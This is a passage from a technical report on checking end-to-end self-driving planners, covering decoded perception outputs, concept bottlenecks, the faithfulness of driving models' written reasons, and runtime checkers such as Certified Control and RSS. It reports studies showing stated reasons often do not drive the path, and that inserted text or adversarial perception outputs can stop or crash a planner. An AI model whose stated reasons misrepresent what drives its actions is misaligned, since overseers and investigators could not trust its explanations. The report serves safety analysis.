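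For comparison, they wrote a simple planner that read only the decoded boxes. It kept a constant speed and braked only if a box appeared within two metres to either side of the car's course and less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Obstacle | UniAD's network alone | UniAD with its optimiser | Braking rule on UniAD's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing car | 87.8% | 34.8% | 9.6% |
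| Oncoming car | 98.4% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Crossing car | 79.6% | 78.8% | 100% |

UniAD's decoder located the standing car in 97 to 98% of cases within 25 metres, yet the network usually drove into it. A two-line braking rule could use this information, but the learned planner did not act on it. The braking rule did worse than UniAD against crossing cars, and braking alone cannot avoid a car coming head-on. The optimiser, which reads predicted occupancy, prevented most of the collisions with standing cars. But it adjusted each point of the path separately, and sometimes made the car steer into the obstacle and accelerate just before impact.

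Ljungbergh and colleagues considered whether unrealistic images had caused the crashes. UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on the original images and 0.489 on rendered copies, so the rendered images were good enough for its perception. The researchers attribute the crashes to the gap between ordinary training data and emergencies. Their renderer could not draw people, so the study did not include pedestrians, and both networks date from 2023. VAD's developers had anticipated the problem and trained it with penalties for plans that conflict with its own boxes and forecasts. Without an optimiser, it still hit the standing car in 96.2% of runs. *UniDrive-WM* (2026) uses a similar penalty for paths that cross the network's predicted boxes. The penalty applies only in training, and VAD's crashes are a reason to doubt that it helps in situations missing from the training data.

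*Perception in Plan* (2025) argues that extracting scene features has become reliable, and that the main difficulty is now using them for planning.

### Planning from the decoded outputs alone

Look kept UniAD's perception frozen and replaced only its planner with sixteen textbook planners. Their only information about the scene was UniAD's decoded objects, forecasts, occupancy and road masks, though they also received the route command and the car's own motion. Look tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts other cars. HUGSIM's score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress along the route with safety and comfort.

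UniAD's own planner, including its optimiser, scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the sixteen replacements scored higher, and the best reached 41.8. Picking the best of sixteen inflates that figure a little, but the runner-up scored 41.0, and Look had tuned the planners on other data. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner hit one in 13. UniAD's collision rate of 39% is close to the 34.8% that Ljungbergh and colleagues found in a different simulator.

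UniAD's planner had access to more information than the textbook planners, so it did worse because it used that information poorly, not because information was lost. Planning from decoded outputs alone still has drawbacks. WA-JEPA, a 2026 end-to-end model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, and the textbook planner suffered wherever the decoded output was deficient. For example, UniAD's road masks often miss the branch that the route takes, so the textbook planner left the route more often in turns. The simulator also does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to swerve round an obstacle.

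The same experiment includes the opposite case, where the decoded output was wrong but the plan turned out well. In some scenarios, another car steers at the test vehicle. UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn, so the textbook planners had nothing to react to, and the best of them scored no higher than UniAD in these scenarios. In the runs where that planner did worst against UniAD, UniAD's learned planner had set off faster and was already past when the other car arrived. This was due more to timing than foresight, but someone reviewing only the forecasts would have expected a crash.

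Jain and colleagues met a similar problem when they used stated facts to limit a planner that already drove well. They added a path scorer and a memory of the previous plan, neither of which reads the facts, and then capped the distance travelled at the vision-language model's stated free distance. On ordinary scenes, the cap lowered the score from 90.2 to 88.2. An earlier version of the model had placed the free distance within two metres of the truth in only about three scenes out of four, and when a planner must obey a readable output, errors in that output become driving errors.

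Good average perception does not remove this risk, even when the decoded outputs are the sole route to the planner. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception outputs that score very highly on the usual quality measures but still make a planner fail. They found such outputs for two planners in simulated towns and on simulated highways. The failures were isolated among harmless outputs, so random testing could easily miss them. An average detection score therefore cannot replace the bound on d(z) in the stopping argument, and engineers have to show that the planner copes with every output within the bound.

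### What the outputs are still good for

Even a side output helps engineers find faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of Look's runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault was in the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be perception or planning. Look did not give the textbook planner the simulator's true boxes, which would have helped separate those cases. Engineers can make that substitution directly in a modular stack, but in an end-to-end system they first have to attach a second planner that reads boxes.

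Decoded outputs are less conclusive after a real crash. If the log shows the pedestrian in the right place, investigators know that the network's features contained enough information to locate her, and they can concentrate on how the planner used it. If the log shows no pedestrian, the fault may lie in the features or only in the decoder, in which case the planner may have been responding to her. Agarwal lists clearer attribution of faults among the advantages of compound AI. In a mixed design, this advantage applies to faults in the tracks, but not to a plan that went wrong through the embeddings while the tracks were correct.

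The outputs also help in training, where they add a point to the driving score, make results steadier and provide the penalties for collisions. Analysts can use them as a reference too. Guo and colleagues needed decoded boxes to judge which objects should matter before they could test which ones did, so their test left out any object the network had missed. A runtime checker can also compare each planned path with the decoded objects, so an output that the planner never uses can still make the car stop.

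A side output need not add any computation while the car is driving. Because the planner does not depend on the decoder, a developer can leave the decoder out of the car and run it later on the stored images from a crash. To do this, the developer must keep those images, the exact version of the network that was driving, and a decoder trained for that version. A requirement to keep all three would be much easier to write than a requirement on how the plan depends on the decoded output, and an inspector could check it without access to the weights.

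## Concepts and written reasoning as checkpoints

Some designs attach words, rather than positions in metres, to the plan. The output may be a label such as "approaching a stopped vehicle", or a sentence stating that the car will slow down for a red light. A passenger can understand either one immediately, and an engineer can compare it with what was on the street.

### How a concept bottleneck works

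A concept bottleneck is a layer of scores for human-named concepts that sits between a network's features and its decision. Developers choose the concepts and label training images with the ones that apply. The network learns to turn its features into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and a final stage computes the decision from the scores alone. This is the same arrangement as the sole-route wiring, except that the decision is computed from concept scores instead of positions.

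Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final stage adds up three scores:

braking = 3 × (stopped vehicle ahead) + 5 × (pedestrian crossing) + 4 × (red light).

The car brakes when the total exceeds 2. Scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.1 give a total of 3.35, so it brakes, and an engineer can see that the stopped vehicle contributed 2.7 of that. Setting the vehicle's score to zero leaves 0.65, and the car drives on. With such a simple bottleneck, an engineer can calculate the result of a dependence test from the weights without running an experiment.

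The scores are coarse, however. "Stopped vehicle ahead" may score 0.9 at both 15 and 30 metres, so a final stage that reads only the score cannot choose where to stop. Developers can add the distance as another output, which turns the bottleneck into something like an object list, or they can let the final stage also read the network's other features, which lets information bypass the concept scores.

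The decimals in a concept score can also carry information that nobody intended. If developers train the whole network on driving quality, it may learn to output 0.91 for a pedestrian who is looking at her phone and 0.93 for one who is watching the car. Both scores correctly indicate a pedestrian, but the final stage can treat them differently. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but it would also discard information about how certain the network is.

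### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a developer of driverless cars, added concepts to an existing planner, a deep network that processes camera and lidar data. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and MIT AeroAstro names Eoin Kenny as lead author and Momchil Tomov of Motional as a senior author. CW-Net connects to the planner and, according to MIT News, translates the planner's internal reasoning into concepts that faithfully describe the car's decisions. The training data contained 130 million examples, according to Jalopnik's *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech*. Each scene had several labels, such as direction, slowing, intersections, traffic lights, pedestrians and what the car was following.

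A wrapper of this kind must pass two tests to count as faithful. The car must choose nearly the same paths with the wrapper as without it, or the concepts describe a different planner. Changing a concept must also change the decision in the way its name implies, or the concepts are only a side output.

In one road test, the car stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but CW-Net's output was "approaching stopped vehicle". An engineer trying to fix the problem would collect more images of cones if they accepted the driver's explanation, but would examine how the planner responds to stationary vehicles if they accepted CW-Net's. The label alone does not prove which explanation is right, because a cone that the planner detected correctly could still trigger the wrong concept. Replaying the recording with the cone edited out, and again with the concept's score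 lowered, would help settle the question.

In another test, the car repeatedly had trouble detecting cyclists. The driver noticed this and adjusted the car's speed and course to avoid problems. Such cases support the claim in the paper's title, which Motional gives as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A mental model here is a person's expectation of what the car will do next. A driver who knows that the car misses cyclists can take over before it reaches one.

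This evidence is about drivers and does not show that the car would be safe without one. The driver could see the cyclists independently of the system, compare them with its output and respond safely to the difference. A driverless car has nobody to do this, and its planner would still miss the cyclists. Individual road cases also give no rate of missed cyclists, which a safety case needs. Motional calls CW-Net a step towards systems that are "ultimately safer", which is a hope about later development.

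### Driving models that write a reason first

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Researchers have studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo models most, partly because NVIDIA releases the trained weights. Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, takes camera images and the car's recent motion and writes one sentence that names a manoeuvre and its cause, such as moving right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. It then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

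Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* how the sentence affects the path. A language model writes the sentence, and a second network generates the path from the language model's internal state. That state depends on the images as well as the sentence, so the images can also affect the path directly. AutoVLA, a research model, writes a longer explanation and then continues the same sequence with symbols that stand for short movements. In ORION, another research model, the planner receives one learned vector instead of the text. The planner in the OmniDrive model does not depend on the written reasoning.

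*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, points out that going straight from images to a path is easier than writing a reason and deriving the path from it. A network rewarded only for its path therefore tends to learn the direct route and bypass the written reason. Long texts also take too long to write while driving. A faster model may still drive better for having been trained on written reasons, even though its path no longer depends on them.

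### Deleting, replacing and reversing the text

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested how much the model's path depends on the text it writes. They kept the images fixed, edited the text, generated the path again, and measured the average distance between the old path and the new one. Even a harmless rewording moves the path slightly, so they subtracted that amount. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

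The table gives the results in metres. The ORION figures come from a different set of recordings from the other three.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten to a different one | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
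| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depends much more on having some text than on the decision in that text. Deleting the explanation moved the path six times as far as inserting a decision from an unrelated street. Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its path changed when the sentence named a different manoeuvre, but deleting the sentence had no more effect than rewording it, apparently because the path generator can work from the images alone.

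Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak because the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh comparison, since a car with no view of the street may plan almost anything, while changing "left" to "right" in a sentence about passing a truck should move the path by only a metre or two. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres, enough to close the gap between the stopped car and the pedestrian in the example at 50 km/h. The measure also covers only the size of the change, not whether the car did what the new sentence described.

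An edited sentence also contradicts the images. If someone changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is in plain view, a good planner should still stop. A planner that responds little to false text can therefore be safer, although its text is less useful as a checkpoint.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) found a much larger effect in simulation, where the car moves and errors accumulate. It inserted text into Alpamayo 1.5 as the model drove along an empty city road in CARLA. When the text was about a car that was not there, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds than without the insertion. On a suburban road, the model tended to get stuck while its own text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. With inserted text about accelerating, it finished the route in every trial.

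These results are strong evidence that the text can control Alpamayo 1.5's speed. An invented speed bump in the text can therefore stop the car, much as an incorrect free distance lowered driving scores in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. The effects on the earlier Alpamayo-R1 were three to five times weaker. Both studies of the two versions link the difference to reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good outputs. The version of R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had not gone through it.

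### Text that matches the path

A simpler check compares the model's text with its path. Manalu and colleagues took every scene where the model's text gave its direction as left or right, and recorded which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from one set of recordings and 66 of 74 from another. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

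AutoVLA's text therefore agrees with its path, although the path hardly depends on the stated decision. The two can agree because the same images and route instruction can produce both. An investigator who found them matching in a log could not conclude that the stated reason had caused the manoeuvre.

The low figures for Alpamayo probably overstate its inconsistency. On a road that bends to the right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was pointing. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided this problem by having people judge the paths. They collected 150 pairs of sentences and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real recordings. The path matched the sentence in 74 of the 100 pairs with a usable sentence.

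Inconsistent paths were also more often unsafe (seven of 26, compared with two of the 74 consistent paths). The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to make a mismatch worth investigating.

Editing the images shows whether the text changes when the scene does. Manalu and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the object each sentence named, along with its shadows and reflections, and then ran the models again. None of the new sentences treated the removed object as still there, but the path did not always follow the new sentence. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's sentence changed from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed almost the same.

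Yu, Feng and Elbaum report that another team disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that its planned path moved 5.3 times as far when its written reasoning changed as when it did not. A change in the reasoning is therefore a useful signal of a change in the plan, but it may not be the cause, because a disturbance large enough to alter the reasoning will often alter the path directly.

### How often the stated reason is true

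Yu, Feng and Elbaum asked whether the sentence could serve as a specification for the path. They required that the facts the sentence states be visible in the images, that the manoeuvre be safe, and that the facts justify the manoeuvre. People judged each sentence without seeing the path. Fifty of the 150 sentences failed, 43 of them because a stated fact was wrong or had no visible support. One sentence gave the car ahead as the reason for keeping a distance, but that car was in the next lane.

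| Manoeuvre in the sentence | Usable sentences |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 |

Yu, Feng and Elbaum chose scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so their failure rate of a third does not apply to ordinary journeys. The pattern is still discouraging for safety, because the sentences were most reliable in routine driving and least reliable where the car has to judge a gap or the layout of the lanes. There were only eight cases of yielding, the manoeuvre most relevant to pedestrians.

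Rare hazards are harder still. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used an image generator to insert dangers such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text responded properly to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its path did so in 15.4%. In only 4.6% did both respond, with the path following from the hazard stated in the text. These figures are weak evidence about real roads, because the models had never trained on artificial images and Google's Gemini model did the grading. But if the text failed this often on real roads, it would be a poor record of what the network had detected.

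### Training the text to be faithful

Foutter and colleagues, at Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the network reached its decision. Reinforcement learning may improve the driving without making the reasoning more faithful. They compared Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after this training, and had a person judge the written reasoning. The path often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

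They then trained a separate network, called Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies at five points between the image, the scene description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. They used its judgements as a reward to train their own planner. On recordings from Germany, the share of outputs with no inconsistency was 61.4%, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for its path. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

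Gemini provided the labels that Pinocchio learned from and also graded the final planners, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with Gemini. In scenes with inserted hazards, the new planner linked its path to the hazard in only about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three for Alpamayo 1.5.

Foutter and colleagues also prove that consistency cannot establish faithfulness. If the path depends only on the text, every step will be consistent. But a network can also write a perfectly consistent explanation while computing its path in some other way, and only a dependence test can rule that out.

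### Could either support a requirement about pedestrians?

Concept scores and written reasons differ on the four conditions for a specifiable quantity:

| Condition | Concept score | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes, once developers define the concept | Partly, since "pedestrian" refers to something but "safe gap" needs a definition |
| Independent measurement | Yes for presence, but rarely for distance or timing | Only after a person or another model interprets the sentence |
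| Sole route | Only in a strict bottleneck | No, in the Alpamayo models and AutoVLA |
| Stable meaning | Yes, if the definition stays fixed | Partly, since retraining can change which facts the model mentions |

Developers can make it clearer what their words refer to, and easier to measure, by defining the words in physical terms. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) describes a vocabulary whose terms a program can apply using positions, speeds and maps, such as whether one road user is following, overtaking or crossing in front of another. Its terms for risk combine the gap, the relative speed and the braking needed to avoid a collision. "Pedestrian in the path" could similarly mean that a person will enter the strip of road the car is about to cover within four seconds. Testers could then check every frame against an independent record of the street.

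With that definition, engineers could test a concept score against part of the requirement "shall report every pedestrian in the path". They could stage encounters and record how far away the pedestrian was when the score first passed 0.5. The output need not contain a distance, because engineers can measure it in the test. They could require the score to pass 0.5 while the pedestrian is still at least 25.5 metres away, and count how often it failed.

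The word "every" is harder to verify. A single score for the whole scene is the same whether the network has detected one of two pedestrians or both, so it would not reveal a missed child behind a detected adult. Separate scores for each patch of road would fix this, but the result is close to an occupancy grid with categories. A single score also gives the planner no position, so engineers could not combine the requirement with a proof that the car stops two metres short. The planner would have to get the distance from another source, which would need its own requirement.

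Written reasons in their present form cannot support the requirement. Alpamayo generates one sentence about the cause of a manoeuvre, so if the sentence omits a pedestrian, the network may have failed to detect her, or she may not have affected the decision. Developers could train the model to list every person and their distance, but the list would be a set of decoded outputs in prose, and a table of numbers would be easier to check.

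Interpreting free text also adds errors that are far more frequent than the failures engineers want to measure. Yu, Feng and Elbaum used a language model to sort the sentences by type, and Manalu and colleagues used one to extract the stated decisions. When Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements of consistency with those of four people, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the step. The perception requirement in the pedestrian example allows 5 failures in 100 million encounters. A model that is wrong one time in twenty could not confirm that the requirement was met, however many sentences it processed. People would have to replace free text with fixed terms or check the sentences themselves.

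Engineers can write a weaker requirement on the text and path together, for example that the path must slow the car whenever the text states that it will stop. They can check this without a record of who was on the street, and the Virginia data suggest that it would catch some unsafe paths. But a car would still meet the requirement if it missed a pedestrian, wrote that nothing ahead needed attention and kept its speed.

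## Runtime checkers outside the network

A runtime checker is a separate component that receives each path the learned planner proposes while the car is driving. It either passes the path to the controls or substitutes a safe manoeuvre, usually braking. Engineers can then write their requirements for the checker, which they try to keep small, and leave the planner large and opaque. If the checker has its own way of observing the street, it can also catch a pedestrian the network missed.

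The idea of a runtime checker is older than learned driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is at risk. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as another example. The aircraft runs a complex flight controller in parallel with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

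The takeover has to come early enough for the fallback to work. The car in the pedestrian example needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a checker that first rejects a path at 20 metres can reduce the impact speed but not prevent the collision. Designers of Simplex systems therefore work out the states from which the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe, and switch controllers at the edge of that region.

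### Certified Control

Simplex guards against a bad controller but not against bad perception. Both controllers work from the same interpreted sensor data, so if perception misses a pedestrian, neither brakes. Daniel Jackson and colleagues considered giving the checker its own simplified perception system. They decided against it because they wanted a checker that was small enough to verify, tolerant enough not to intervene needlessly, and sensitive enough to catch real dangers.

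In snow, it is hard for a checker to avoid false braking, detect real obstacles, and stay simple enough to verify. Some lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes and return early. A checker that reacts to a few early returns will brake on an empty road whenever it snows, but one that ignores a tenth of them may also ignore a motorcycle. Distinguishing snow from a motorcycle takes more complicated software, which is harder to verify.

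Certified Control leaves that work to the main driving software and has the checker test only the result. Finding evidence that a road is clear is much harder than checking it. The process has five steps:

1. The main software proposes an action, such as continuing ahead.
2. It selects sensor readings that support the action. With lidar, these are points where pulses hit something beyond the stopping distance, and the software leaves out the snowflakes.
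3. It puts the action, the readings and any interpretation of them into a certificate. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the software can select readings but cannot invent or alter them.
4. The checker tests the certificate. Every point must lie beyond the stopping distance, the points must reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section, and the gaps between neighbouring points must not exceed a set limit.
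5. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead. If it fails, the checker blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

A lidar pulse that reached a point 30 metres away had a clear path to it. If the points cover the lane with gaps of at most 0.3 metres each way, any solid object larger than that inside the stopping distance would have blocked at least one pulse. The main software cannot hide an obstacle by leaving out the points that fell on it, because that opens a gap, which is large for a pedestrian and small for a snowflake.

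### Tests with confetti and plastic cables

Jackson and colleagues built the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti standing in for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates while confetti fell on an otherwise clear path. When the researchers changed the main software so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the checker found the gaps and rejected the certificate. These demonstrations did not measure an error rate.

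The checker has 32 lines of code, and the software that produces the certificate has 2,162. This comparison overstates the design's advantage because 2,064 of those 2,162 lines are general-purpose libraries, but the difference would be much larger with a real driving network. The team proved by hand that the 32 lines apply the tests correctly, and used a theorem prover to confirm the argument about gaps for up to 100 points.

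The proof covers only objects above a minimum size, which depends on the lidar. The model car's lidar fires 16 rows of pulses about two degrees apart, so the rows are 0.87 metres apart at 25 metres. A standing adult would block at least one row, but a crouching child could fit between two. The checker also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The team had not yet implemented signing for lidar readings, though its timing tests suggest that signing and checking 100 points would take 1.4 milliseconds.

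A second certificate covers lane markings. The main software submits a camera image and the lane lines it found. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then looks for matching bright edges in the image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, the checker caught several wrong lane lines. It also rejected certificates where queueing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 metres.

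Jackson and colleagues assume that a logical safety case can justify the design of the main software, and they contrast this with end-to-end learning. An end-to-end planner does not select laser points for a certificate as it plans, but a separate program could assemble one for the path it proposes, because the checker does not depend on where a certificate came from. The sensor is a larger obstacle, because a laser return is physical evidence of empty space and a pixel is not. A car without lidar, such as a Tesla, could not supply this certificate.

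### The following-distance rule

The lidar certificate shows that the road is clear at one moment, but other vehicles move. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the Mobileye rules that Yu and colleagues used as a stand-in for a planner, deals with moving traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes an accident. They do not promise that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

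Their rule for following another car assumes that the front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car may accelerate until it responds, and then brakes at some minimum rate. The distance is safe if the cars still do not touch:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2bᵣ − v_f² / 2b_f

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, bᵣ is the rear car's minimum braking rate, and b_f is the front car's maximum braking rate. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the rear car travels at 25 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

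| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response | 25 × 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Extra travel if it accelerates | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Its braking distance from 26 m/s | 26² ÷ 8 | 84.5 |
| Less the front car's braking distance | 20² ÷ 16 | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | | 72.25 |

When the gap falls below 72.25 metres, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. When several cars are nearby, the software applies the rules to each one separately and uses the strictest result. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

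The rule does not depend on how the rear car's software works, so a checker can apply it to an end-to-end planner's path. But the checker needs the front car's speed. If its estimate is 2 m/s too high, the last term becomes 22² ÷ 16 = 30.25 metres and the rule gives 67.0 metres, which is 5.25 metres too short. In the worst case the rule allows for, the rear car would hit the front car at about 6.5 m/s, or 23 km/h.

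Engineers can turn this into a perception requirement. If they limit the speed error to 2 m/s, the checker can subtract 2 m/s from every reported speed. For a reported 20 m/s, it would then require a gap of 77.0 metres, and allowing for a one-metre error in the measured gap would raise that to 78.0 metres.

Some inputs are assumptions that no sensor can confirm. The proof fails if the front car can brake harder than assumed. To allow for any braking rate, engineers would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 97.25 metres in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call that extremely defensive and want regulators to set reasonable values. The rear car's own braking matters more. If a wet road cuts it to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to 100.4 metres, so the checker also needs an input for whether the road is wet.

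### What the checker has to perceive

For other traffic, the following-distance rule needs only the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed, and both can be specified. The checker does not need to know whether the vehicle is a van or a tractor, or what its driver intends. It therefore brings back requirements on perception, but they cover fewer quantities and apply to a smaller component than before the move to end-to-end driving.

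The list of quantities gets longer as hazards are added. The pedestrian in the first example is 40 metres ahead and walking towards the road. A checker that examines only the strip of road the car will cover finds nothing wrong until she steps into it 1.8 seconds later. The car is then 15 metres from her and needs 23 to stop. Braking at the 6 m/s² used earlier, it hits her at about 35 km/h.

Engineers could extend the checked area to the pavement, but the car would then stop for everyone waiting at a kerb. A checker that brakes only for people about to cross needs each person's position and walking speed, and a prediction of what they will do. Adding these brings back much of the perception interface that the end-to-end design removed.

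| Check | What the checker must know | An example it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path ahead | Solid objects within the stopping distance | A person about to step off the kerb |
| Following distance | Gap, speed of the vehicle ahead, grip of the road | A load falling from a lorry in the next lane |
| Staying on the road | The car's position on a map | Roadworks newer than the map |
| Stop signs and red lights | Position and state of each signal | A police officer directing traffic |

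*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) proves its single-lane rule only for two vehicles in one lane, with a "no comet" assumption that excludes everything else from the scenario. Braking can also be the wrong response, for instance on a railway crossing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that most runtime filters check for collisions and road boundaries. Its checker also tests whether a command would still let the vehicle finish its task and keep out of restricted areas.

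### When the checker misses the same pedestrian

Suppose, with invented figures, that an end-to-end planner mishandles one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 and the checker misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both fail in one encounter in ten million, which is the 10⁻⁷ target from the pedestrian example. But if the checker misses half of the pedestrians whom the planner mishandles, both fail in one encounter in 20,000, which is 500 times the target. The factor c in the product bound accounts for this dependence, and here it is 500.

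Shared cameras are the most obvious reason a planner and its checker would fail together, since low sun can blind both. A checker with its own neural network may also repeat the planner's mistakes, as the paired networks of Gottschalk and colleagues did. Waymo's checking layer is AI-based, so its independence from the planner has to be shown by testing.

A checker that reads the network's own decoded outputs is the least independent kind. If the network's features do not represent a pedestrian, the planner drives on, and the checker finds no conflict because the decoder reports nobody. Such a checker can still catch bad decisions. A simple braking rule applied to UniAD's boxes avoided most of its planner's crashes into stationary cars. Engineers can therefore claim protection when the planner ignores objects the network has detected, but not when the network misses them.

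A lidar certificate avoids most of these links if the planner uses only cameras. Developers who also feed lidar into the planner, as Waymo does, lose part of that separation. They could reserve one sensor for the checker, but the planner would then have less information.

### Needless braking

A checker that tests ten paths a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one path in a million, the car brakes needlessly about every 28 hours. The planner in the invented example, which encounters a pedestrian every ten hours, needs the checker to intervene only once in 100,000 hours, so almost every intervention would be a false alarm.

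False alarms are also dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. If one needless stop in 1,000 ends in a rear-end crash, this checker causes three or four such crashes for every pedestrian collision it prevents. A pedestrian collision is usually much worse, so the checker may still be worth using, but its false alarm rate matters as much as its miss rate. To brake needlessly only once in 1,000 hours, it could wrongly reject at most one path in 36 million.

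Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the car brakes. This prevents braking for brief errors, but not for a reflection that looks like an obstacle for two seconds. It also delays necessary braking. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, waiting for two more frames at ten frames a second adds 2.8 metres to the distance at which the checker must first detect a pedestrian.

Guan and colleagues warn that a strict runtime checker can stop the car from moving, that a lenient one lets more unsafe plans through, and that a checker can hide weaknesses in the planner. They ask researchers to report what triggers each checker, how often it intervenes, and how its interventions affect progress and comfort. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a good collision score comes from a car that hardly moves.

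### What developers say they do

Agarwal says that GM's guardrails can use the outputs of the network's perception decoders. To the extent that they rely on those outputs, they cannot detect a pedestrian the shared encoder missed. He also says that guardrails make a pure end-to-end model safer, but that the model remains difficult to inspect and validate.

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* recommends guardrails and good estimates of uncertainty for generative AI in cars. It describes Halos, a safety programme announced in March 2025 that includes an "algorithmic safety layer". According to the report, the company's architecture uses diverse and redundant computers, sensors and software. A parallel software stack fits that description, but its value as a checker depends on which sensors and training data it shares with the main stack.

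In 2021, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve proposed that a learned driver should recognise when it has no clear decision and hand control to a simpler system that stops the car. This makes the network responsible for part of the checking, so it will not hand over if it is wrongly confident that nobody is on the road. They also wanted interpretable methods alongside the learned driver, which could work without relying on the network.

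Mobileye's RSS is the most fully specified of the four rules, but *Certified Control* points out that its check runs as the last phase of planning and relies on the car's full perception system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely instead on redundant sensing, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object, which raises the same question of independence.

### Measured effects on end-to-end planners

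*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University, reports the most detailed test. It added a checker to three end-to-end planners, TCP, UniAD and VAD, without changing them. The checker predicts how the car and everything around it will move over the next three seconds, and enlarges each vehicle's predicted outline over time to allow for error. If it predicts a collision or a missed stop signal in enough recent frames, a simple car-following program takes over. This program can also steer round an obstacle, and it takes over when the planner has stalled. It hands control back after a run of safe frames.

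The tests used 220 short routes from Bench2Drive, a set of difficult situations in the CARLA simulator. In one version, a separate network supplied the checker with positions estimated from the camera images. In another, the simulator supplied the true positions.

| | TCP | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes finished without a violation, planner alone | 14.6% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| With the checker, using cameras | 32.7% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
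| With the checker, using true positions | 38.6% | 52.3% | 44.6% |
| Collisions per km, planner alone | 8.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
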